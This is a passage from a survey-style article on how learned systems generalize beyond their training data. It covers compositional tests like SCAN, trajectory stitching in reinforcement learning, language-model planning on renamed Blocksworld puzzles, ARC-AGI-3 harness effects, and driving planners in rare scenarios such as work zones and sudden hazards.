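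Adding a few combinations with "jump" to the training data gives more evidence for this. The network got 38.3% of the remaining combinations right with 8 of them, 77.8% with 16, and 88.4% with 32. A person who knows "run twice" would presumably not need any examples of "jump" in combination. The original test is ambiguous, however, because the training data are equally consistent with "jump" being a verb that never combines. *Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings, Baroni and colleagues, 2018) argued more generally that SCAN does not always capture the kind of generalization it was meant to test.

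The network did poorly on longer sequences partly because it stopped too early. When Lake and Baroni forced it to produce the correct number of actions, its score rose from 20.8% to 60.2%. Even then, it got only 22.8% of the 48-action commands right, compared with 96% of the 24-action commands.

Replacing recurrent networks with transformers has not removed these failures. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) reports that plain two-layer transformers scored zero on the "jump" test under all four training schedules tried. In *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025), transformers trained on SCAN did well on the ordinary split but failed on longer sequences and new sentence templates. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026), accuracy declined beyond 24 to 26 actions under both training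 methods compared. Special training methods do help, and one that adds reusable templates reached 47.8% on the "jump" test in *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025).

More data of the same kind does not seem to be enough either. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) tested networks on images that combined familiar concepts in new ways, and accuracy dropped by 27% to 95%. Adding more examples of the combinations already in training didn't solve this, but adding a greater variety of concepts helped. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) also argues for variety, using SCAN, though most of its results varied greatly with the random seed.

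The networks in these SCAN experiments learned the commands from SCAN itself. A large language model's training text already contains "jump" and "twice" in many combinations, so a high score on the "jump" test would not show that the model can use a new verb correctly after one example.

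## Can learned planners find plans unlike any in their training data?

A planner can sometimes solve a new task by joining parts of recorded sequences, which researchers call stitching. Suppose a delivery firm has recorded two routes, A-B-C and D-B-E, and needs to send a van from A to E. The recorded routes include A-B and B-E, but nobody has driven the whole route A-B-E.

### Joining two recorded routes

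Value learning finds the route by estimating how useful each move is for reaching the goal. Its best-known form, temporal-difference learning, updates the value of one move using the value of the next. If arriving at E earns a reward of 1 and each extra step lowers the value by a tenth, it works like this:

1. All moves start with a value of 0.
2. In D-B-E, the move from B to E earns the reward, so its value becomes 1.
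3. In A-B-C, the first move leads to B. The best move from B is now worth 1, so the move from A to B gets a value of 0.9.
4. The new van drives from A to B because that move has a positive value. At B, it takes the move to E, worth 1, over the move to C, worth 0.

The third step joins the routes. The van that left A went on to C, but the update uses the best move available at B instead.

A planner that imitates whole trajectories treats each one as a demonstration of how to reach the places on it. Each training example consists of a place, the move taken from it and a goal, which is a later place on the same trajectory. If the training trajectories are A-B-C and D-B-E, the move from A to B appears with the goals B and C, and the move from D to B appears with the goals B and E, so no example pairs the starting place A with the goal E.

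In such a small network the planner may still succeed, because B is the only recorded move from A. If the record also contained a route A-F-G, it would give no evidence that B is a better first move than F. A planner that uses the whole prefix could also choose the wrong move at B, because the only recorded route that begins with A-B continues to C.

*Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) proved that collecting more data in the same way does not always solve this problem. If drivers who start at A never go to E, even an infinite record of trips contains none from A to E.

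They also found that a widely used set of maze tests hardly tested stitching, since most of the start and goal pairs in the tests already occurred together in the training data. In their own mazes, each group of training routes stayed within one region, and the test required routes between regions. Two imitating planners did poorly, including the Decision Transformer, which predicts the next action from the history and the goal. Ten times as much data barely improved it, and adding layers made no difference.

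Changing the training examples helped more. Ghugare and colleagues took an example, looked for another trajectory that passed near its goal, and replaced the goal with a later place on that trajectory. In the delivery record, "from A, go to B to reach B" would become "from A, go to B to reach E". This raised each planner's success rate in five of six mazes, and the largest improvement across all their experiments was a factor of 2.5. But the method needs a reliable way to measure how close two points are. Two points on opposite sides of a wall may be close in a straight line but far apart by road, and the new example would then be false.

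Nearness matters because most trajectories never cross exactly. A robot, for example, almost never returns to the same position and posture. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) tested stitching on a six-by-six board where an agent carries boxes to target squares. In training, the agent moved all the boxes from one quarter of the board to an adjacent quarter. In the test, it had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter, a task that can be split into two moves between adjacent quarters, like those in training.

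A standard value-learning method was almost perfect with one box but never succeeded with four. The agent sometimes carried a box towards the final quarter before the others had reached the intermediate one, which produced an arrangement it had never seen in training. Such arrangements are easy to reach, because only about 20% of the 58,905 ways to place four boxes on 36 squares keep all the boxes within two adjacent quarters.

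Bortkiewicz and colleagues also ran a test in which the agent could solve the task without leaving familiar arrangements. It trained with one of three boxes already on its target and then had to move all three. Several methods that learn only from how whole attempts end also did well, although many researchers had thought that stitching required temporal-difference learning. Using a larger network improved the results more than changing the kind of learning did. Extra layers didn't help the Decision Transformer, but the two findings don't necessarily conflict, because these agents estimated values instead of imitating and collected 500 million steps of experience themselves.

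Stitching is still difficult for planners that learn from a fixed record. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) describes a newer set of tests, OGBench, in which some training data contain only short segments that the planner must combine into longer routes. *ASTRO* (2025) reports that existing methods score low on these data unless it adds artificially joined trajectories to the training set. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) instead adds learned values to a planner that learns by imitation.

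### Searching before acting

A planner can also join familiar steps after it receives a task, if it has a model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. It can simulate many sequences and carry out the one with the best predicted result. From the four transitions in the delivery record, a search starting at A would find both A-B-C and A-B-E. The chess transformer in the previous section chose its moves without such a search.

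Search can test sequences that nobody has recorded, but it also tends to select sequences that look best only because the model overestimates them. The more sequences a planner tries, the more likely it is to find one of these.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this effect in planners that receive a picture of the goal. In each round, the planner simulates 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal, and generates the next 300 from them. On a task that required steering through a door in a wall, the plans worked in 56% of cases after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted distance from the goal kept falling over the first 30 rounds.

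An error in the training data caused most of these failures. The agent moved twice as far in the pictures as in the stored positions, so the model learned to underestimate the effect of an action by half. Its accuracy on held-out data looked normal. When Tian and colleagues corrected the positions and continued training the model, the success rate after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 82%.

The problem also occurred when a robot arm had to move a cube. The final plan failed on 16% of the problems that a plan from an earlier round had solved. Only 3% of the planned actions were outside the range of the training data, so most of the failures came from unfamiliar combinations of familiar actions. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and search method. In seven of them, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six,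 it failed on at most 8%.

A planner can reduce this problem by searching for less time, carrying out its plan and then planning again from wherever it ends up. On the wall task, this raised the success rate to 88% by the second plan. Tian and colleagues also trained a small network to estimate which actions would connect each pair of predicted states, and penalized plans whose actions didn't match. That raised the success rate of a single 30-round search from 39% to 76%. But the penalty didn't significantly help planners that rarely had the problem, and in one case success fell from 67% to 52%. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) instead retrains the model on corrected versions of the trajectories that the planner proposes.

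### Language models and renamed blocks

The planners above had to learn what their actions do. Planning puzzles for language models usually state the rules in full, and the hard part is finding a valid sequence of actions.

*PlanBench* (2022) introduced a set of such puzzles, and the best known come from Blocksworld, where a hand rearranges stacks of blocks. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) lists the hand's four actions: pick up, put down, stack and unstack. The hand holds one block at a time and can take only a block with nothing on it. If C is on A and the goal is to have A on B, a valid plan is to unstack C from A, put down C, pick up A and stack A on B.

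Mystery Blocksworld has the same rules as Blocksworld but uses different words. In the best-known version, which *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) lists among 20 sets of names, the same plan becomes feast C from A, succumb C, attack A and overcome A on B. The new names don't affect a classical planner, a program that searches using the formal rules, but they do affect a language model that relies on what it has read about stacking blocks.

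*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, September 2024) reported results on 600 Blocksworld puzzles with three to five blocks. The best ordinary language model solved 62.6% with the usual names, but no such model reached 5% with the Mystery names. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 97.8% with the usual names, 52.8% with the Mystery names and 37.3% with random strings. On 110 larger puzzles that used the usual names but needed at least 20 steps, it solved only 23.6%. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 small puzzles in about a quarter of a second each. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) found that renaming also lowered o1-preview's score outside Blocksworld, from 94% on 200 delivery puzzles to 52% on a renamed set.

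### Frontier models beside classical planners

These scores are out of date. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compares language models with classical planners on 360 newly generated tasks in eight domains from an international planning competition. Some of the Blocksworld tasks had hundreds of blocks. The language models could not use other programs, and each classical planner had 30 minutes per task on a single processor core. The table shows how many tasks each solved with the usual names and with random strings in their place.

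| Solver | Usual names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |

Random names still lower every language model's score, but by only 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 26% for GPT-5 and 41% for DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro also used many more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks.

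Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the classical planners depends on the choice of domains. It did best in Childsnack and Spanner, two domains with repetitive patterns of actions, where it solved 89 of 90 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 53. In the other six domains together, it solved 156 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 181. In Rovers, it solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

The tasks were new, but they came from existing domains. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified renamed domains from their structure, including Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. It did this in four of the eight domains. In the other four, renaming lowered its total only from 141 to 134, so recognition can't explain most of its success. These four domains are also public, and nobody outside Google knows how many similar tasks were in the training data.

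Learned planners can now produce long plans too, but length alone is weak evidence of a difficult search. GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps in a domain about lifts. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks. This takes at most four actions per block, so applying the same simple rule to 400 blocks could produce a valid plan of 1,600 steps that is a new sequence but uses no new method.

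That rule also wastes moves when some blocks are already in the right place. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, and they note that classical planners still have a decisive advantage at finding a shortest one. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) likewise argues that the number of tasks solved can hide differences in plan quality.

Classical planners can run out of time on tasks that a language model solves. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 48 of a set of complex Blocksworld tasks, taking 102 seconds on average. With a limit of 300 seconds, the classical planners Fast Downward and OPTIC solved 13 and 22 of them, respectively. The researchers chose these tasks to strain the classical planners, so the result doesn't show how often language models have this advantage.

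Names can still matter a great deal for other models. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed a growing share of the terms in small Blocksworld tasks without changing the rules or the shortest plans. For the model they tested, the share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40.0% with complete renaming. The model never declined to answer, but more of its plans contained badly formed or forbidden actions.

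### What an external checker guarantees

A plan checker such as VAL can stop invalid plans from reaching the user. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) proposes a general design in which a language model suggests plans and separate programs test them. If a plan fails, the checker can return the reason, such as "A has another block on it", and the model can try again.

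Suppose a model's plans are valid 40% of the time, so a user who accepts the first plan gets an invalid one 60% of the time. If an exact checker tests each plan and the model gets up to five independent attempts, the user gets a valid plan 92% of the time and no plan the other 8%. Real attempts are not independent, because a model can repeat the same mistake, so the success rate may be lower than 92%, but the checker still rejects every invalid plan.

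A second language model, or the same one asked to check its own work, gives no such guarantee. If it accepts 90% of valid plans and half of invalid ones, only about 55% of the plans it accepts will be valid. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that language models at the time were no better at checking plans than at producing them. Valmeekam and colleagues cite earlier tests in which a language model with an external checker solved 82% of Blocksworld tasks and 70% of delivery tasks.

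A checker can't establish that a task is unsolvable, because rejecting many plans doesn't prove that no valid plan exists. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 Blocksworld tasks with impossible goals, it correctly labeled 27 as impossible and produced a full plan for 54. A checker would have rejected all 54 plans. But o1-preview also labeled 11.5% of the solvable tasks with random names as impossible, and a checker can't catch those errors because there is no plan to check.

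The guarantee also covers only the rules in the checker. If those rules list a bridge as open when it is closed, the checker will accept a route across it. The wall and cube planners had no exact rules to check against, so Tian and colleagues could only test whether a plan was consistent with the model's own predictions.

### When the rules are unknown

The ARC-AGI-3 test consists of turn-based games that people can solve without special knowledge. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026), so it must explore to work out what its actions do and what counts as winning, and then plan. The test also measures how many actions the player needs, so trying everything is a poor strategy.

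When ARC Prize released the ARC-AGI-3 test in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%, according to figures that ARC Prize rescored in April. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on another. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and determines what information the model keeps between turns.

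ARC Prize ran Astra on two harnesses, with six settings for how much it reasons. On the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
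| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Because the model is the same in both columns, most of its failures on the Standard harness can't come from an inability to discover the rules or plan in such games. It more likely lost information between turns that its notes did not replace. The harness mattered more than the reasoning setting. Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort on the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort on the Standard harness.

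Each score therefore measures a model together with its harness. The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all play under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter score is closer to what a customer would get from a product that uses OpenAI's own memory features. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although the lower score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison uses the Standard harness for both models, where Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%.

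The harness probably lowered earlier models' scores too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and condensing the history tripled Sol's score. If the same factor applied to Sol's 7.8%, its score would rise to about 23%, still far below Astra's score on either harness.

In unfamiliar games, Astra kept notes on the positions of objects, the effects of each control and the remaining steps of its plan, using a shorthand it made up for the game. In a separate experiment where it could run code, Astra wrote programs to search for routes through a maze, predict the movements of guards and compare its predictions with what happened. It used the same method of searching a model of consequences, but it built the model during the game and could correct it before relying on it.

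Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels when run on the Provider Adapter at maximum effort. This is good evidence that it can plan in games whose rules it has to discover, although OpenAI has not disclosed how much practice on similar games its training included. ARC Prize also notes that the games have fixed rules and goals, and that an action always has the same effect in the same state. A planner can therefore rely on what it learned from a failed move when it tries again.

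## What does a driving planner do in a scenario outside its library?

The planner is the part of a driving system that chooses the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. Unlike a player in a puzzle game, it must handle unusual situations correctly the first time, using rules its designers wrote or patterns it learned from ordinary traffic. In most of the tests below, it receives the exact positions of other road users, so its mistakes come from planning, not vision.

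### How a planner learns from recorded drives

One widely used scenario library is nuPlan. To build it, Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (*Towards learning-based planning*, 2024) recorded 1,282 hours of human driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore and sorted the situations into 73 types. They left out night driving and heavy rain because these conditions would have made it harder to track other road users accurately.

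Most learned planners imitate human drivers. Each training example contains the map, the positions and speeds of nearby road users, and the path the driver then took. Training adjusts a neural network until the path it outputs is close to the driver's.

An open-loop test compares the planner's path with the human driver's recorded path, then puts the car back where the human driver was. In a closed-loop test, the simulated car follows the planner's path and continues from wherever it ends up. The other vehicles either replay their recorded movements or react to the car. Those that react use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a simple rule that keeps a vehicle on the centre line of its lane and at a safe distance from the one ahead.

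The closed-loop score is a weighted average of time to collision (weight 5), progress (5), speed limit (4) and comfort (2). A drive that is perfect except for covering only 60% of the expected distance gets (5 + 3 + 4 + 2)/16, or about 0.88. Leaving the road reduces the score to zero, and causing a collision can too.

| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, reacting traffic |
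|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line at constant speed | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| IDM rule | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Raster network (learned) | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| UrbanDriver (learned) | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

UrbanDriver predicts what a human driver would do much better than the IDM rule does, but it drives worse. Like the networks trained on expert Othello games, it has learned little about what to do after a mistake, so small errors build up once the car leaves the human path. Karnchanachari and colleagues add that the IDM rule may have an unfair advantage, because the reacting vehicles follow a similar rule. That can't be the whole explanation, since the rule also drives better than UrbanDriver when the traffic only replays its recorded movements.

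Learned planners also perform worse in cities they weren't trained on. Karnchanachari and colleagues trained a version of UrbanDriver only on Las Vegas. When other traffic reacted to it, it scored 0.57 in Las Vegas, 0.50 in Boston, 0.32 in Pittsburgh and 0.18 in Singapore, where people drive on the left.

### Three ways to choose a path

The usual rule-based planner in these studies is PDM-Closed, which won the first nuPlan competition. It works in four steps:

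1. At the start of the drive, it finds the centre line of the lanes along its route.
2. At every time step, it generates 15 candidate paths by shifting that line sideways and varying the speed.
3. It simulates each candidate and scores it for collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort.
4. It follows the candidate with the best score.

PDM-Closed's scoring formula closely follows nuPlan's, so the planner directly maximizes something very like the score it will receive, while an imitating network is trained only to match human drivers. This difference probably accounts for part of PDM-Closed's lead in the tests below.

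Learned planners output a path directly or use a learned formula to rank candidates. Hybrid planners combine learned and rule-based planning, often by adding the network's path to the rule-based candidates and using the rules to choose among them. *SAH-Drive*, by Fan, Cui and colleagues (2025), instead switches between a learned planner and a rule-based one. If only one planner's best path has an acceptable score, the car follows that path. If neither does, the car follows the learned planner, which may find a way out. If both do, the choice depends on how well each planner has done recently.

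### Adding obstacles to familiar streets

The usual test of ordinary driving is Val14, which has 1,118 nuPlan scenarios of 14 types, according to *Rethinking Closed-loop Planning Framework for Imitation-based Model Integrating Prediction and Planning* (2024). Although PDM-Closed can't change lanes, it scores 92 out of 100 on Val14.

Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) built interPlan to find out what such a score indicates about rare situations, and describe it in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* They added obstacles, road users or new destinations to nuPlan scenes. The test has ten scenarios of each of eight types, three of which are lane changes in light, medium and heavy traffic. A car that gets stuck in front of an obstacle scores zero. The planners had trained only on ordinary nuPlan data. The table shows results for five of them, with the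 three lane-change types averaged. The last is a hybrid in which a language model selects the manoeuvre.

| Planner | Val14 | interPlan | Construction zone | Crash site | Jaywalkers | Edging past a parked car | Overtaking in the oncoming lane | Lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanDriver (learned) | 50 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| DTPP (learned) | 73 | 25 | 18 | 18 | 44 | 10 | 0 | 37 |
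| IDM (rules) | 77 | 31 | 0 | 0 | 66 | 0 | 0 | 61 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92 | 42 | 18 | 0 | 48 | 74 | 9 | 62 |
| Language model with PDM-Closed | – | 53 | 27 | 20 | 48 | 93 | 28 | 70 |

Even a score of 42 overstates how well PDM-Closed did. More than half of it comes from the lane-change scenarios, in which the car never reached the lane it was supposed to reach. It scored 62 points there for driving safely and smoothly in the wrong lane. IDM got nearly three quarters of its total in the same way. These averages mostly reward familiar driving, although the test was designed to measure something else.

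In the hybrid, a language model with seven billion parameters picks one of five manoeuvres every second: follow the lane, merge left, merge right, overtake, or stop and wait. PDM-Closed then computes the exact path. The hybrid scored 53, compared with 42 for PDM-Closed alone. It scored 48 with a larger version of the same language model and 40 with GPT-3.5. Language models that had to output the path themselves scored between 16 and 22. There were only ten scenarios of each type, so a single scenario can change the score for its type by ten points.

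Hallgarten and colleagues also checked whether they could have found rare cases in the existing data. PDM-Closed scored below 60 in 51 Val14 scenarios. Twenty of these had simulation faults, such as a car that started off the road, and eight had another simulated vehicle driving dangerously. Thirteen involved basic mistakes, such as getting stuck at a stop line. The remaining ten were six collisions with pedestrians and four at merges, and the simulator's crude model of other road users contributed to these as well.

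### How much of the difficulty is changing lanes?

Better rules removed most of PDM-Closed's disadvantage on interPlan. *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) extended PDM-Closed into a planner called RAD, which recalculates its route at every step, considers neighbouring and oncoming lanes, and favours paths that end nearer the destination. When the way is blocked, RAD relaxes the penalties for leaving the lane or driving against traffic. It also considers typical manoeuvres taken from nuPlan's human drivers.

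RAD scored 72 on interPlan. LAD, the group's learned planner, uses a small language model and scored 40. A hybrid of the two scored 74, only two points more than RAD alone. If this test used the original 80 scenarios, turning two complete failures into perfect scores would raise the score by more than that.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that many scenarios labelled "hard" are geometric problems, which a planner can solve once it can change lanes, and their results support this. But interPlan had been public for two years, and RAD's new abilities match the failures that Hallgarten and colleagues had described. The score of 72 therefore shows that engineers can write rules for rare situations they know about. Because a rule-based planner's library includes what its designers know, the score doesn't show how RAD would do in a situation they had never considered. New scenario types could test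 this, and interPlan's configuration interface makes them easy to build. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) used the interface to create another set of rare scenarios.

### Work zones from dashcam video

The scenes in interPlan are partly invented, whereas *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds real work zones from dashcam videos. Some of the same researchers worked on RAD-LAD. A small nearby object and a large distant one can look the same in video from a single camera, so the team matched the videos with Google Street View images taken at known positions to work out the scale of each scene and the car's path through it.

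The researchers recovered 4,244 scenes from videos in 17 US cities, then used the drivers' paths to filter out bad reconstructions. The drivers had avoided accidents, so their paths should score well in the simulator, and a score of 90 or less probably meant an error in the scene or the map. Removing the low-scoring scenes left 2,201. The planners had trained on nuPlan, so these scenes are out-of-distribution in the strict sense. The next table gives the planners' scores and the percentage of scenes with a collision.

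| Planner | Score, replayed traffic | Collisions, replayed traffic | Score, reacting traffic | Collisions, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF (learned) | 17.7 | 4.3% | 18.0 | 4.3% |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 24.0 | 51.8% | 31.3 | 39.1% |
| Pluto (learned version) | 32.7 | 10.5% | 40.3 | 6.8% |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 53.0 | 2.2% | 53.7 | 1.8% |
| Pluto (hybrid version) | 57.5 | 4.7% | 59.7 | 1.6% |

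PDM-Closed beat the purely learned planners by 20 to 35 points when traffic was replayed, but its lead over the best of them shrank to 13 points when traffic reacted. Among the learned planners, PlanTF avoided most collisions by hardly moving, while Diffusion Planner kept driving and collided in half of the scenes.

When Ghosh and colleagues removed every other road user and left only the cones, barriers and signs, PDM-Closed's score rose by just three points and Pluto's learned version did slightly worse, so other traffic was not the main problem. nuPlan also contains cones and barriers, so the individual objects were familiar, but the planners handled their arrangement badly. These arrangements often send cars out of their usual lane.

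A second comparison supports this explanation, showing that Pluto's hybrid version had been following lanes that the work zone had closed. In the main scores, only the lanes along the human driver's route count as usable road. When every mapped lane counted, the hybrid's score rose from 57.5 to 68.8, and the share of scenes in which it left the permitted area fell from 17.8% to 1.2%.

The filter may have made the test too easy. It removes scenes in which correct driving breaks the simulator's normal rules, for example where cones direct cars into the oncoming lane. It therefore probably excludes the most unusual work zones, where the planners might do worse. PDM-Closed would be at a particular disadvantage where a lane change is unavoidable.

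PlanTF improved after training on work-zone scenes from one city, and data from ten cities gave most of the gain. With all 17 cities, it roughly matched the Diffusion Planner that had not been trained on work zones, which is still a low score.

### Do reasoning models cope better with rare events?

Newer driving models take camera images as input and build on large pretrained models with broad knowledge of the world. Some write out their reasoning before choosing a path. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) tested several on KITScenes LongTail, a collection of 1,000 recorded scenarios that includes road closures, accidents, bad weather and fast overtaking.

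Each planned path gets a score from 0 to 10 based on a comparison with several reference paths. A path like an expert's gets up to 10 points, the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed gets up to 7, and a reasonable path that ignores the navigation instruction gets up to 4. A path that leaves the road gets 1, and a path that ends in a crash gets 0.

| Model | Writes out reasoning? | Average score |
|---|---|---|
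| Epona | No | 2.74 |
| UniAD | No | 3.29 |
| DMAD | No | 3.52 |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 3.13 |
| OneVL | Yes | 3.91 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Yes | 4.69 |
| Alpamayo 2 | Yes | 5.06 |

Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generalize better to rare scenarios. Results for three of the four reasoning models support this, but the fourth, AutoVLA, does worse than two of the three models without reasoning. Even the best model's average score is closer to the score for ignoring the instruction than to an expert's score.

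The written reasoning doesn't seem to cause the improvement. When Wagner and colleagues prevented the models from using it, the scores of Alpamayo 1.5, Alpamayo 2 and AutoVLA rose slightly and OneVL's fell slightly. The advantage may come from the underlying models or their training data, which differ in many other ways. Alpamayo 2 carried out every action named in its reasoning in only 14% of the scenarios.

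Most models stated better actions than they took. When Wagner and colleagues used a simple program to turn the stated actions into a path, eight of the ten reasoning models they tested scored higher. The two exceptions were the Alpamayo models, which plan best. All these results are open-loop, so they leave out the errors that build up once the car follows its own path. In a separate comparison, the scoring method correlated only moderately with closed-loop scores (0.59).

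### Teaching a model to brake

*ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) examines the gap between recognizing a hazard and acting on it. The researchers inserted a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car into real camera images, at a place the car would reach in half a second to two seconds. They compared each model's plans for the original and edited scenes. Because the edit added only the object and its shadow, any difference between the plans was a response to the object.

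Six recent models responded weakly to pedestrians. When ReCogDrive had two seconds' warning of a standing pedestrian, its share of safe plans was only 0.4 percentage points higher than if it had not seen the pedestrian. Alpamayo 1.5 had the largest gain, 36 points, on images like those in its training data, but 62% of its plans were still unsafe. In most cases with a pedestrian, both Alpamayo models wrote that the car should slow down or stop, and then planned a path on which it didn't slow down enough.

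Training for better ordinary driving had made this worse. ReCogDrive's score on a standard test rose from 84.1 to 86.5 and then to 90.8 over three training stages. At speeds below 20 km/h, the benefit of seeing a stationary car fell from 10.4 points to 4.9 and then to 3.3. (The first two stages also differ in the component that outputs the path, so training may not explain that whole drop.)

Theodoridis and colleagues then taught ReCogDrive to brake. Rewarding its own safe attempts would hardly have worked, because it made so few. In 300 dangerous scenes with 32 attempts each, only 1.3% of the scenes would have reinforced a safe plan. They instead calculated the right response. If a car travels at speed v and has a distance d in which to stop, it needs a constant deceleration of

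a = v²/(2d)

Braking was capped at 8 m/s², about the limit for a passenger car on a dry road, and the aim was to stop one metre before the object. With two seconds' warning, a car doing 36 km/h (10 m/s) is 20 metres from the object. It has 19 metres to stop, so it must brake at 10²/(2 × 19), or about 2.6 m/s². With half a second's warning, it has only four metres and would need 12.5 m/s². That exceeds the cap, so the car can only reduce the force of the impact.

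The training set combined about 11,700 scenes of this kind with a similar number in which the same objects stood harmlessly beside the car's path. In each round of training, a third of the examples were ordinary drives. The researchers changed only the component that outputs the path, not the one that interprets the images.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted people and cars: gain in safe plans from seeing the object | 0.5 points | 41.4 points |
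| Inserted animals, absent from this training: same measure | 0.1 points | 28.1 points |
| Unedited images with a nearly stationary vehicle ahead: safe plans | 6.8% | 54.2% |
| Ordinary driving score | 86.2 | 86.0 |

The model also braked for animals, a kind of object that had not appeared in its braking lessons. It braked in unedited scenes too, where the researchers changed only the speed that the model received as its own, so it had not merely learned to brake whenever an image looked altered. However, it still planned unsafely in almost half of those unedited scenes. The model is also unlikely to have become too cautious in general, because it planned a much shorter drive less than 1% of the time in the original scenes.

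### Are the scenarios endless and the behaviours few?

Theodoridis and colleagues argue from this that developers could directly teach a model the responses to hazards and rely on it to apply them in scenes it has never encountered. They reason that nobody can list every strange thing that may appear on a road, but the responses needed, such as an emergency stop, are far fewer. Large models also often recognize a hazard already.

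The experiment is good evidence only about braking. Braking was the correct response in every dangerous scene of the training set, and it was also a good response to animals and stationary vehicles. The model had to learn whether to brake, but it never had to choose between braking and another manoeuvre. The harmless objects were also always outside the car's path. A plastic bag blowing across a motorway is in the path, and braking hard for it could cause a rear-end collision. We can't tell from the results whether the retrained model would brake for the bag.

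Other studies contain several cases where a familiar response was wrong:

- At interPlan's crash sites, PDM-Closed stops behind the damaged cars, as it would behind a queue. They will never move, so the car has to pass them carefully, sometimes in the oncoming lane.
- In one jaywalking scenario, PDM-Closed steered around the pedestrians at high speed, as it might around a parked car. It should have waited for them to cross.
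- In work zones, planners follow the centre of a lane that the cones have closed.
- Alpamayo 1.5 often responded to an inserted stationary car by keeping its distance, which is the right way to follow a moving one. Its reasoning described the car as stationary in only a third of cases.

None of these scenarios needs a new manoeuvre, but the planner has to recognize which familiar one applies, and two scenes that look alike can call for opposite responses. Hallgarten and colleagues' hybrid comes close to a direct test of this, since its language model only had to choose from five manoeuvres. The car often got stuck because the model kept switching between overtaking and waiting. To pass a crash site, a car has to slow down, check for oncoming traffic, move out, pass and return. Each step may be familiar, but their order and timing have to fit the scene, which makes this a problem of compositional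 generalization.

A short list of manoeuvres also leaves out detail. Wagner and colleagues converted the expert driver's own path into steering and acceleration actions from their list, and the simple program that carried them out scored 5.93 out of 10. A planner that always chose the right action from the list would therefore still not drive as well as the expert.

### When a safe habit blocked the streets

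A familiar response can fail on real roads. On 20 December 2025, for example, a power cut switched off traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and added to the congestion.

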